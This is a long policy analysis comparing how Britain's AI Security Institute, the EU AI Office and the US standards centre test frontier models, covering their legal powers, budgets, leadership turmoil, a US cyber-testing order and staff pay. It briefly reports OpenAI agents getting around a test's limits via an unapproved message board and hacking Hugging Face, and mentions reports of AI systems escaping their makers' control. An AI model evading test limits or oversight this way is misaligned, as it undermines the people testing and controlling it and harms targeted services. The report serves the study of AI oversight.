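Britain designed AISI to inform ministers. During 2026 a growing number of people also wanted someone to constrain developers, and the institute was the obvious candidate. In October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose, and described its position as delicate while calls for regulation grew.

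Those calls had become more urgent after an incident in July, when several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unapproved message board, and hacked Hugging Face. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September to ask what duty companies had to report such events and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), also raised a conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had taken a senior role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of a public agency that funds AI research. Clifford's case did not involve AISI, but Britain's circle of AI experts is small, and many of them move between government and the companies.

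The minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to another committee chair on 23 September that the government was still considering every kind of intervention. The governing Labour party had been more definite before it took office, when its 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that this promise was based on abilities that were hypothetical at the time but have since become real, citing the thousands of unknown security flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model found.

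The most detailed criticism came from Parliament on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise but pointed out that it is not a regulator. The committee warned that while companies cooperate only by choice, AISI may not see a new model before it comes out or hear about incidents, and nobody has to act if the institute and the company disagree about a model's risks.

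That last problem would remain even if every developer shared everything. If AISI found that a model's safeguards failed against a simple attack, the developer could reply that the failure was too rare to matter and release the model anyway, even if AISI had the better evidence.

The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's framework. A better-funded AISI could help with a few of them, such as independent verification of safety claims, but most need legislation or a political decision. For example, nobody has defined which risks are acceptable or has the power to halt a deployment. Companies have no general duty to report incidents, and whistleblowers lack protection. The committee insisted that decisions about acceptable risk belong to a government that answers to Parliament. This division of labour is fair, because AISI's scientists can estimate how likely a model is to help an attacker but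 have no mandate to decide how much of that risk the public should bear.

The committee thought new powers would not be enough, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, and Chinese firms in particular release models with open weights. It therefore wanted international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety, alongside domestic law.

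There is also a serious case for leaving AISI as it is. If sharing an embarrassing test result could lead to a fine rather than a difficult conversation, a company's lawyers would want to read the result first, and AISI might see less. One possible compromise is for Parliament to give AISI a right of access and leave penalties to another body. Britain divides air safety this way: the Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why aircraft crash without assigning blame, while the Civil Aviation Authority regulates airlines. The separation would not be perfect, since a regulator would want to act on what AISI found, but it would preserve some of the companies' candour. The committee seems to want a similar arrangement, because it asked the government to protect voluntary cooperation and also called for statutory access.

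AISI's directors added to the pressure on 29 November. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, which appeared to be speeding up development. They stressed that they were highly uncertain, but believed capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

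The next day, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read parts of the letter aloud to a committee of senior MPs. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the transcript. He told them that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He proposed four principles: human control at every level, transparency from developers, independent verification, and a focus on AI's benefits. He suggested that independent experts might work inside the companies. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked whether the companies would accept this, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that people at the leading companies, including Anthropic, were themselves worried about the lack of guardrails.

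The letter shows that a measurement institute can influence a government without legal powers. Within a day of receiving it, the Prime Minister had changed the government's public position on AI, partly because of what the institute said. But the four principles are only a starting point for talks in the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. They oblige no company to do anything, so AISI still depended on companies' consent after the speech.

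### What the AI Office can demand

The European Commission created its AI Office in 2024, inside its digital policy department. Under the AI Act, the Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models, and it leaves the daily work to the Office. The law covers any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

All these companies have to keep technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. British MPs were asking for several of these duties in November 2026.

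The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The enforcement powers build on one another:

- Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and information from a developer. Officials can also conduct interviews.
- Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, where the member states sit. The Commission can then require access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.
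- Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. It can also have the developer restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it.
- Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules, gives misleading information, refuses access or ignores a required measure.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million risks a fine of up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover, while a company with a turnover of €20 billion risks up to €600 million. The Commission has to keep each fine proportionate. A large developer that expects a new model to earn billions may be willing to pay a fine, but it would be less willing to lose the right to sell the model in the EU,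 so the power to restrict or withdraw a model is probably the stronger threat.

The Commission planned for about 140 staff when it set up the AI Office, and in 2025 it reported more than 125, including technologists, lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators. AISI's figure of more than 100 counts only technical staff, so the two totals are not directly comparable. Only part of the AI Office's staff supervises models, because the Office also promotes AI in industry, supports research and robotics, and coordinates policy. The technical side of supervision falls mainly to one unit, AI Safety.

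In summer 2026 the Commission announced 38 more posts. If all of them add to the 125, the Office will grow by about 30%. How much supervision improves depends on how many of the posts go to people who can test a model and how fast the Commission can hire them. Some critics think the Office needs to be much larger still.

The Office can also call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts from outside the Commission. The panel advises on which models pose a systemic risk and helps to develop evaluation methods. If it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the Office a "qualified alert", which gives the Office grounds to open an evaluation. If the panel needs information from a developer, it can ask the Commission to request it. The Commission may also appoint outside experts, including panel members, to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. The Office therefore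 doesn't need to employ every specialist it uses, but someone on its staff has to be able to judge their work.

By early December 2026, no fine under these powers was publicly known. This is little evidence of how strict the Office will be, because the Commission must send a developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply before imposing a fine, and four months is very little time for a contested case. The Commission may also request documents without announcing it, so outsiders could easily miss the first steps of an investigation.

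### The two bodies compared

| | AISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff (June 2026), plus policy and operations | More than 125 in total (2025), only some of them in technical supervision; 38 posts announced in summer 2026 |
| Budget | £66 million a year (June 2026); an extra £120 million pledged in October 2026 | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Access to models | By agreement, often before release | By legal demand, for models on the EU market |
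| Powers | None over developers | Requests for documents, interviews, evaluations, restriction or withdrawal of a model, fines |
| Independence | Part of a government department; relies on developers' goodwill | Part of the Commission, which takes the formal decisions; the Scientific Panel is independent |
| Publications | Test results, research, open-source testing tools | Mainly guidelines, templates and the code of practice |

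Neither body is as independent as a court or a central bank. AISI answers to ministers who also want AI companies to invest in Britain. The Commission negotiates trade with the United States, whose government has repeatedly attacked European digital rules, and it will have to decide whether to fine American companies under one of them. At either body, superiors could ignore an official's unwelcome report. AISI is partly protected because it publishes many of its results, and a minister who ignores a public finding has to explain why.

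AISI's technical skill is also easier for outsiders to judge than the AI Office's. Anyone can read how AISI measured a model's hacking ability, download the software and try to repeat some of the work. In May and June 2026 alone, AISI published a report on whether AI will become harder to oversee, released a benchmark of whether AI systems admit to being AI, and made parts of its research software public. The AI Office mostly publishes guidance for companies on how to comply, which is natural for a regulator that may have to keep evidence confidential for a case.

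### If a developer refused access tomorrow

Suppose that a large US developer finishes a new model and declines to let either body see it.

AISI would first try to persuade the company, and ministers would call its executives or the White House, as they evidently did in the autumn. If that failed, the institute would have to wait for the model's release. If the model was sold as a service, AISI could test it as any customer could, but only with the public safeguards on, so its scores would be a lower limit on what the model can do. If the developer released the weights, AISI could test the model properly, but too late to influence the release. The institute could also announce that the developer had refused, which might embarrass a company that advertises its commitment to safety but would have little effect on others.

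The AI Office could do more if the developer wanted to sell the model in the EU. It would probably begin with an informal exchange, which the AI Act calls a "structured dialogue", and then formally request documents. If the answers were insufficient, it could consult the AI Board and demand access to the model by a fixed date. A developer that missed the date would risk a fine of up to 3% of its turnover. It could ask the EU's Court of Justice to review the fine, which could take years. In the meantime, the Commission could try to restrict the model. To restrict it because of a systemic risk, however, the Commission would need an evaluation that had raised serious and substantiated concerns, and such an evaluation is hard to produce without access. It might instead have to rely on the developer's failure to meet its other duties, such as documentation.

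A developer can also keep its model out of the EU altogether, which leaves the Office with little to enforce. A model that only selected US organisations can use, such as Mythos 5.1, is probably not on the EU market, so the Commission might not have obtained it through its powers any sooner than Britain did through diplomacy. Delaying a European launch hurts the developer, but it also hurts European firms that want the model, including those that need it to find flaws in their own systems, and these firms would complain to the Commission.

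If the developer gave in, AISI could start at once, with its existing tests and staff who have run them on many earlier models. The AI Office might need to bring in contractors or panel members, and it would have to document every step well enough to defend the result in court. If the tests revealed a problem, however, the AI Office could order the developer to fix it, which AISI could not.

In this case the EU can follow a legal procedure, while Britain can only make a request. The procedure is clearly more useful against a company that wants European customers and hopes to avoid scrutiny. The difference is smaller than the legal texts suggest when a company is acting on the wishes of its own government or can do without the European market. A government that wanted the strengths of both would need staff like AISI's, powers like the Commission's, and probably also a market that developers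 are unwilling to give up. Britain could create the powers through legislation, but it could not create such a market that way.

### Institutes elsewhere

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) lists Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore as having institutes similar to AISI, and South Korea has one too. Most of them build on existing organisations. Japan's sits within a state agency for information technology, Singapore's at a university research centre, and South Korea's at a national electronics laboratory, where it opened in November 2024 with plans for about 30 staff. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years, less in total than AISI receives in one year, and India chose a network of universities and other partners over a single large laboratory. Published staff figures are rare and often describe plans, so a ranking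 by size would be unreliable. Several of these institutes, together with AISI, the US centre and the European Commission, belong to an international network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Members have jointly tested, for example, how models behave in different languages, which helps smaller institutes learn methods they could not develop alone. AISI also makes agreements with individual partners, including one with the Australian institute in May 2026 to share research findings and good practice in evaluation. Neither network membership nor these agreements give an institute the right to see a model. An institute that has early access under an agreement with a developer generally needs the developer's permission to share that access, so the network could not have given AISI the model that Anthropic withheld in September.

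## The United States centre for AI standards: mandate, money and independence

In September 2026 the White House wanted US agencies to test new American models before AISI saw them. By then AISI's closest American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its results. Only two months earlier, under its old name CAISI, it had produced the careful assessment of GLM-5.2. Technical capacity depends on independence and continuity as well as on good scientists and working tests.

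Independence is the degree to which an institute bases what it tests, concludes and publishes on evidence rather than on the preferences of its superiors or the companies it tests. An independent institute can still have superiors, as every public body does. A practical test is whether its staff could publish a finding that embarrassed a minister or a large developer and still have their jobs and budget a year later. Continuity is an institute's ability to keep doing the same work when its leaders, its name or the governing party change. NIST's face recognition tests have this continuity, which is why NIST can say how much the software has improved.

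Both affect how useful a measurement is. Readers will ignore an institute's report that a model's safeguards are strong, even if it is correct, if they suspect that officials edited it. And if the engineers who built a test leave, as they did at the invented ministry, their successors may build a different one, and then nobody can tell whether next year's higher score comes from a better model or an easier test.

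Outsiders can judge both properties only from indirect signs: whether a law protects the institute, who decides its budget, who can remove its director, and whether it publishes routinely or only with permission.

### Three names and no statute

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Joe Biden's direction (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). Its early access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI left out other frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anything the institute published about the tests was therefore voluntary from the start.

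President Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but kept the institute. In June 2025 the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He also gave the centre a new mandate, with more emphasis on national security and foreign AI systems.

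The third name came from an executive order and had little to do with the centre's work. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that the order required the whole executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". By 30 September the centre's website used the new name and had replaced "AI" with "SI" throughout.

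The centre's tasks come mostly from the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan gave it seventeen. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, they cover:

- measurement science
- coordination between agencies
- voluntary standards
- security research
- national security evaluations
- analysis of global competition

Lutnick also made the centre the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research. Staff therefore have to look for dangerous flaws in companies' products while helping the same companies get the most from those products. The two jobs can be compatible, since developers usually want to know about flaws, but they conflict when a finding would delay a profitable release.

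The mandate has a weak legal basis. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, notes that the Action Plan uses "should" rather than "shall" when assigning tasks to agencies, so the tasks are recommendations. No statute establishes the centre, so a future Commerce Secretary could change its tasks or close it without Congress repealing a law, much as British ministers could close AISI.

Several bills in Congress would change this. H.R. 9363, by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, seems to be the furthest along. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. The bill would establish the centre by law to evaluate risks to national and economic security and to support voluntary standards, according to the committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. It would also rename the centre the Center for AI Security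 and Innovation, keeping the acronym CAISI. The committee added duties by voice vote, including standards for AI agents and assessments of how far AI can carry out AI research on its own. Another bill, H.R. 10180, would set requirements for the government's memorandums of understanding on AI. ourcongress.app's *H.R. 10180* (2026) lists it as introduced on 27 August and still in committee.

A committee vote is an early step, and any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. A statute could require the centre to publish its results and make the centre harder to abolish, but the administration could still replace its director, and Congress would still set its budget each year.

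### How much money the centre has

Published figures for the centre's budget range from $10 million to $28 million. They measure different things:

| Figure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Congress's allocation for fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026 | Enacted |
| About $15 million | That allocation plus half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years | Available in fiscal 2026 |
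| $20 million a year | The amount that H.R. 9363 would authorise for 2027 to 2032 | Approved in committee |
| $27 million | The administration's request for fiscal 2027 | Undecided |
| $28 million | The same request, as NIST's budget office presented it in June | Undecided |

According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement. Up to $10 million of that is for the centre, which therefore has a maximum but no guaranteed minimum.

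The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects across the government. IFP counts half of it towards fiscal 2026 and arrives at $15 million. The loan agreement predates the Action Plan and describes a narrower purpose, but IFP includes the money because the work overlaps with the centre's current tasks.

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* adds $16 million to the centre's base of $11 million. In June, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) showed an increase of $17 million instead. The extra million is probably an adjustment for inflation. NIST's whole AI budget would rise by $17 million, from $56 million to $73 million, but about $0.9 million of that only covers rising costs across the programme. The slides appear to attribute the full increase to the centre.

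The administration wanted the centre to grow while most of NIST shrank. AI was the only NIST programme it wanted to give an increase beyond inflation. Under its request, quantum research would lose about a third of its money, and fundamental and applied metrology about a fifth. Those cuts could hurt the centre indirectly, because the statisticians and measurement scientists elsewhere in NIST are a large part of what distinguishes the centre from a private testing company.

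The additional money would pay for 34 new posts, with $11 million going to rapid testing of American and foreign systems and $5 million to research and published evaluations. NIST gave Congress targets of eight published reports on frontier models in 2027 and twelve in 2029 with the increase, compared with four and five without it. These targets commit the centre to publishing, but the number of reports is a crude measure of the results, since one thorough assessment can be worth several thin ones and agencies may value the unpublished work more.

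Congress has not yet decided on the request. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the spending bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). It allotted NIST's laboratories $725 million, close to the $729 million requested, but that total does not show the centre's share. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported on 30 November that neither chamber had completed the annual spending bills. A stopgap law keeps agencies running until 11 December, and the most likely next step was another stopgap lasting until February or March.

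A stopgap normally keeps agencies at their existing funding. For the centre this means about $10 million a year, probably without the loan, which covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026. It may therefore have had less to spend in autumn 2026 than in the summer. If Congress approved the full $27 million at the end of March, half of the fiscal year would already be over.

H.R. 9363 would authorise spending on the centre, but Congress would still need to pass a separate law to provide the money. Obernolte called $20 million a year "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The House Science Committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher amount. Members of Congress seem to agree that the centre is too small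 but have not agreed on how large it should be.

### Leaders who left and reports that stopped

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the centre. Within days it dropped Burns for Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Mitchell writes that this happened while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining, whereas ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) describes a director "hired and then fired".

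The department thanked Burns and said only that it had decided to go in a different direction. Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the government. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". The dispute may have cost Burns the job, but the evidence is circumstantial. Either way, the episode could make hiring harder. Few organisations have trained people to test frontier models, and candidates from those organisations now have reason to wonder whether a former employer's disputes will count against them.

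Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios, in *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*, that the appointment had always been temporary. The department's April announcement did not suggest this; it called Fall the "next Director" and praised the leadership Fall would bring. Arvind Raman, sworn in as director of NIST on 30 June, became acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks but had not done so by 8 November.

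The centre reports directly to the director of NIST, so since July Raman has in effect supervised himself. He also has to run NIST, a much larger organisation with laboratories in fields from fire research to quantum physics. Part-time leadership is particularly awkward for the centre because it depends on agreements with companies and agencies, which somebody senior has to negotiate.

The centre published two assessments of Chinese models in July, including the joint test of Kimi K3 with AISI, and then stopped publishing reports. ABC News reports that members of Congress began to ask why in August. The centre was still not publishing in November.

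The government has not explained the halt publicly. ABC News also mentions departures, so staff may have been too busy or too few to finish reports. Officials may have decided to keep results inside the new classified testing process, which was due to be ready on 1 August, or someone may have wanted to avoid awkward findings. The timing best fits a move to the classified process, but that is weak evidence. The centre stopped doing the one thing that NIST had offered as a measure of its success, and no law obliged it to continue.

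In another sign of strain, all six teams listed on the centre's careers page were "not hiring at this time" on 30 September. They included the teams for cyber security, chemical and biological risks, and frontier assessment.

### Closer to the White House

In October the administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news website The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the centre jointly, which would date White House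 involvement to about April, the month of the first leadership change.

Two former government officials later told ABC News that centre officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but they describe a change in the same direction. The change was also part of a wider reorganisation. In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, the administration's AI coordinator and, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026).

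Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry, or make decisions on cyber security and biological weapons for political reasons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told ABC News that the hope was for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make policy in the public interest. No published evidence shows that anyone has changed a finding. The concern is that an official who sits near the President's advisers, and who can lose the post in days, will be more reluctant to write that an American company's new model is unsafe.

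The case for putting the centre close to the White House is more practical. Staff who work beside the National Cyber Director can warn officials there within hours, while even an excellent report from a small unit inside NIST may not reach anyone with authority in time. Supporters also told ABC News that the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It would benefit from both, and its budget is small. The current $10 million is about an eighth of AISI's budget, and even the $27 million request would raise it only to about a third.

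Britain's experience somewhat supports this argument, because the letter from AISI's directors took effect quickly. But AISI also kept publishing, so outsiders could compare what ministers said with what the institute had found. Being close to power is much less risky when an institute publishes its results on a regular schedule, whatever they show. The American centre had already stopped publishing its results when it moved closer to the White House.

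Its earlier reports don't settle the question of independence either. CAISI's assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 all found Chinese models behind American ones. AISI's tests gave similar results, so the findings were probably sound, but they were also welcome in Washington. A published finding that an American developer's safeguards had failed would be a better test of independence. The 2027 budget request isn't reassuring, since it links the publication of evaluations to promoting AI that protects "free speech and American values". Unlike a model's ability to write an attack on a web browser, which can be measured, whether it expresses American values depends a good deal on who is judging.

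### The surprise of spring 2026

The White House had a reason to want AI testing done closer to it. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a large jump in AI systems' ability to carry out cyber attacks on their own. According to IFP, the federal government was largely unprepared despite more than a year of warnings. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting.

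Access to the models was uneven too. Anthropic had limited Mythos to about 40 organisations because of the model's hacking ability. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, was reportedly using it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, still had no access weeks after the release.

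IFP wants a much larger budget for the centre, so it has an interest in describing the episode as a failure of readiness, though the events are hard to explain otherwise. Money for testing may not have prevented them. More evaluators might have told ministers earlier how capable the next models would be, but they could not have got Mythos for CISA, because Anthropic decided who received it. Getting access required an arrangement with the developers.

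### What Executive Order 14409 does

Trump signed such an arrangement on 2 June 2026. He had recently backed away from an earlier draft order on AI safety, which Mythos had partly inspired, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The final order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells CISA's parent department to make defensive tools available to agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, and to include the most capable models where appropriate.

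The section on testing gave officials 60 days to set up a voluntary process, which would work roughly like this:

1. A developer approaches the government about a model that is still under development.
2. The government tests the model's hacking ability with classified benchmarks.
3. The Director of the NSA decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model", meaning that its abilities exceed a threshold.
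4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that companies running critical infrastructure can fix their systems early.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be taking part. The period ends when trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. The order expressly rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

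The benchmarks cover only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the definition, even though the centre has a team for chemical and biological risks.

The order doesn't name the centre. It directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop the tests and the voluntary framework in consultation with several others, including the director of NIST. The NSA, an intelligence agency, decides whether a model is covered, and NIST is not on the shorter list of those it must consult first. Reuters nevertheless describes the centre as having a role in the testing framework, and the centre's experience with models and developers would be useful there.

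The Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers, said the scheme could fall short if a large developer declined to take part, the definition was too narrow, or 30 days was too short to find the risks. The order provides no new money. It would also put sensitive details about powerful models into government systems, making those systems attractive targets for hackers.

Developers may also have less freedom than the word "voluntary" suggests. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, and a developer that knows this may hesitate to refuse a request.

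Officials finished the framework on time or nearly so. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The official said the administration would discuss it with companies the next day. The framework was still unpublished in September. Later that month, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a separate voluntary safety pact. By 8 November the administration had not said how it would monitor the pact either.

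### One agency as author and judge

The main objection to the order is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside body to catch mistakes. Mingyan Liu makes this argument in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). There are also no published criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so a company denied early access can't tell whether the refusal was fair.

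Mistakes are likely even if everyone is competent and honest, because a secret test has the same statistical uncertainty as a public one. The NSA's benchmarks might also suit one company's models better than another's, and outside researchers couldn't repeat the test to find out.

The NSA would decide which models the government should see first, but it also has its own interest in powerful hacking tools. Part of its job is to break into foreign systems, and it was reportedly already using Mythos. This interest gives it no obvious reason to overlook a dangerous model, but it might set the threshold low to see more models. It might also prefer to keep a newly found software flaw for its own use when the public would be safer if the flaw were fixed.

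There are still good security reasons for secrecy, beyond keeping the questions out of training data. If a threshold were published, developers would know how to stay just below it, and foreign governments would know which abilities worry Washington. Realistic hacking tests may contain flaws that nobody has repaired, so publishing them could help criminals. Developers may also share more with an agency that is used to keeping secrets, and the order commits the government to protecting their intellectual property. The NSA probably knows more about offensive hacking than any other part of the government, so giving the job to somebody else would have drawbacks too.

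These arguments are much stronger for hiding the test questions than for hiding everything else. NIST already keeps the photographs in its face recognition tests secret while publishing the results. The NSA could likewise publish the kinds of ability it tests, how often repeated runs give different results, and which models it has designated, without revealing any tasks. Whether to publish the exact threshold is harder to decide, because doing so would help both companies that want to comply and those that want to avoid scrutiny.

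Liu accepts that the benchmarks should stay classified and that cleared agencies should make the final decision. Liu proposes that research centres with security clearance check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. The extra check would take up part of a window that lasts 30 days at most. The proposal would give NIST a clearer role than the order does, but NIST would need enough staff to carry it out. When Liu wrote on 9 October, more than two months after officials had finished the framework, the government still had not publicly defined a covered frontier model.

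## Hiring and keeping technical staff in government

Liu's proposal would give NIST more work, and NIST would have to compete for staff with leading AI developers that can pay several times as much. Low pay is the best-known obstacle, but governments also lose candidates through slow hiring, unsuitable tests and jobs that end after a year or two. Some of these obstacles cost little to remove. AISI has removed more of them than the AI Office has, which probably explains much of why AISI has grown faster.

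### What governments and developers pay

Most of the AI Security Institute's technical job offers in August and September 2026 were between £65,000 and £145,000, according to adverts such as *Misuse Red Team*, which was for people to attack models' safeguards.

In February, the American centre offered an AI research scientist a salary of $121,785 to $197,200 (NIST, *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems*, 2026). NIST runs its own pay system, but this range matches the General Schedule, the pay scale for most federal office staff. The Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table 2026-DCB*, which covers the Washington area, lists the lower figure as the starting pay for grade 13 and the higher one as a legal cap. Staff in the top grade, 15, reach the cap at the sixth of ten steps, so the last four steps bring no raise.

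The EU AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in autumn 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, and EU staff pay little tax on their salaries.

Developers publish some of their salaries too. In February, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) offered £250,000 to £270,000 for safety research. A later listing for the same post, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, gave 260,000 to 370,000, presumably also in pounds. OpenAI's *Researcher, Training*, also for London, has a wider range because it covers more levels of seniority. Google DeepMind's *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026) gives American pay for a senior safety post.

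| Employer and post | Published yearly pay | Date | Extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, technical staff | £65,000–£145,000 | August–September 2026 | Pension contribution of 28.97% of base salary |
| US centre, research scientist | $121,785–$197,200 | February 2026 | Federal benefits |
| AI Office, various posts | $55,000–$120,000 | Autumn 2025 | Low tax |
| Anthropic, safety researcher, London | £250,000–£270,000 | February 2026 | Shares |
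| OpenAI, training researcher, London | £170,000–£445,000 | Undated | Shares |
| Google DeepMind, senior safety researcher, US | $262,000–$365,000 | June 2026 | Target bonus of 25%, shares |

The comparison is rough because the jobs differ in seniority, but OpenAI's lowest London salary is £25,000 above AISI's highest. AISI's top salary is worth about $195,000, nearly the same as the American cap, but the US centre has to compete with American salaries. Google DeepMind's lowest figure is a third above that cap before any bonus. Company shares widen the gap, and Transformer reports that technical staff at the leading companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year in total.

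### Obstacles other than pay

Governments lose some good candidates when hiring is slow, because those candidates usually have several offers. In this field, people normally start work one week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). LawAI's *US Tech Force*, an analysis of a federal hiring programme, reports that ordinary federal hiring in the United States takes about 100 days and that a security clearance typically takes two to six months or more. If one follows the other, a recruit waits five to nine months.

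Selection methods can also screen out the right people. Candidates for the AI Office's contract posts have to pass a computer-based multiple-choice test that the EU uses for contract staff of all kinds. When the US centre was still called CAISI, NIST issued an advert for hacking specialists to work there. It required a degree in computer science, or one with 30 semester hours of mathematics, statistics and computing, including calculus, so a brilliant self-taught hacker would be rejected at this stage. Staff also read only the first two pages of a CV. The AI Security Institute sets applicants for *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* a task closer to the job, a take-home exercise that they then discuss with someone who already does that work.

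Rules on nationality and security clearance limit who can apply. The AI Office can hire only EU citizens. NIST wanted its hacking specialists to hold a current top-secret clearance, which favours people from the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and their contractors over people from AI developers. AISI may take applicants of any nationality for its misuse team, but the programme manager needs a clearance that normally requires having lived in Britain for five years.

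People who accept a technical job in government may have little chance to build a career there. In the United States, some technical posts last two years, and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) lists limited promotion prospects among the known barriers to hiring. Only 7% of federal employees are under thirty, so new graduates may also have few colleagues their own age to learn from.

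Researchers need computing power to run large experiments and stay good at their work. Without it, their skills and publications look dated to the next employer after a few years. AISI's adverts prominently offer ample computing power and access to unreleased models. For some candidates, this may matter as much as another £20,000 a year.

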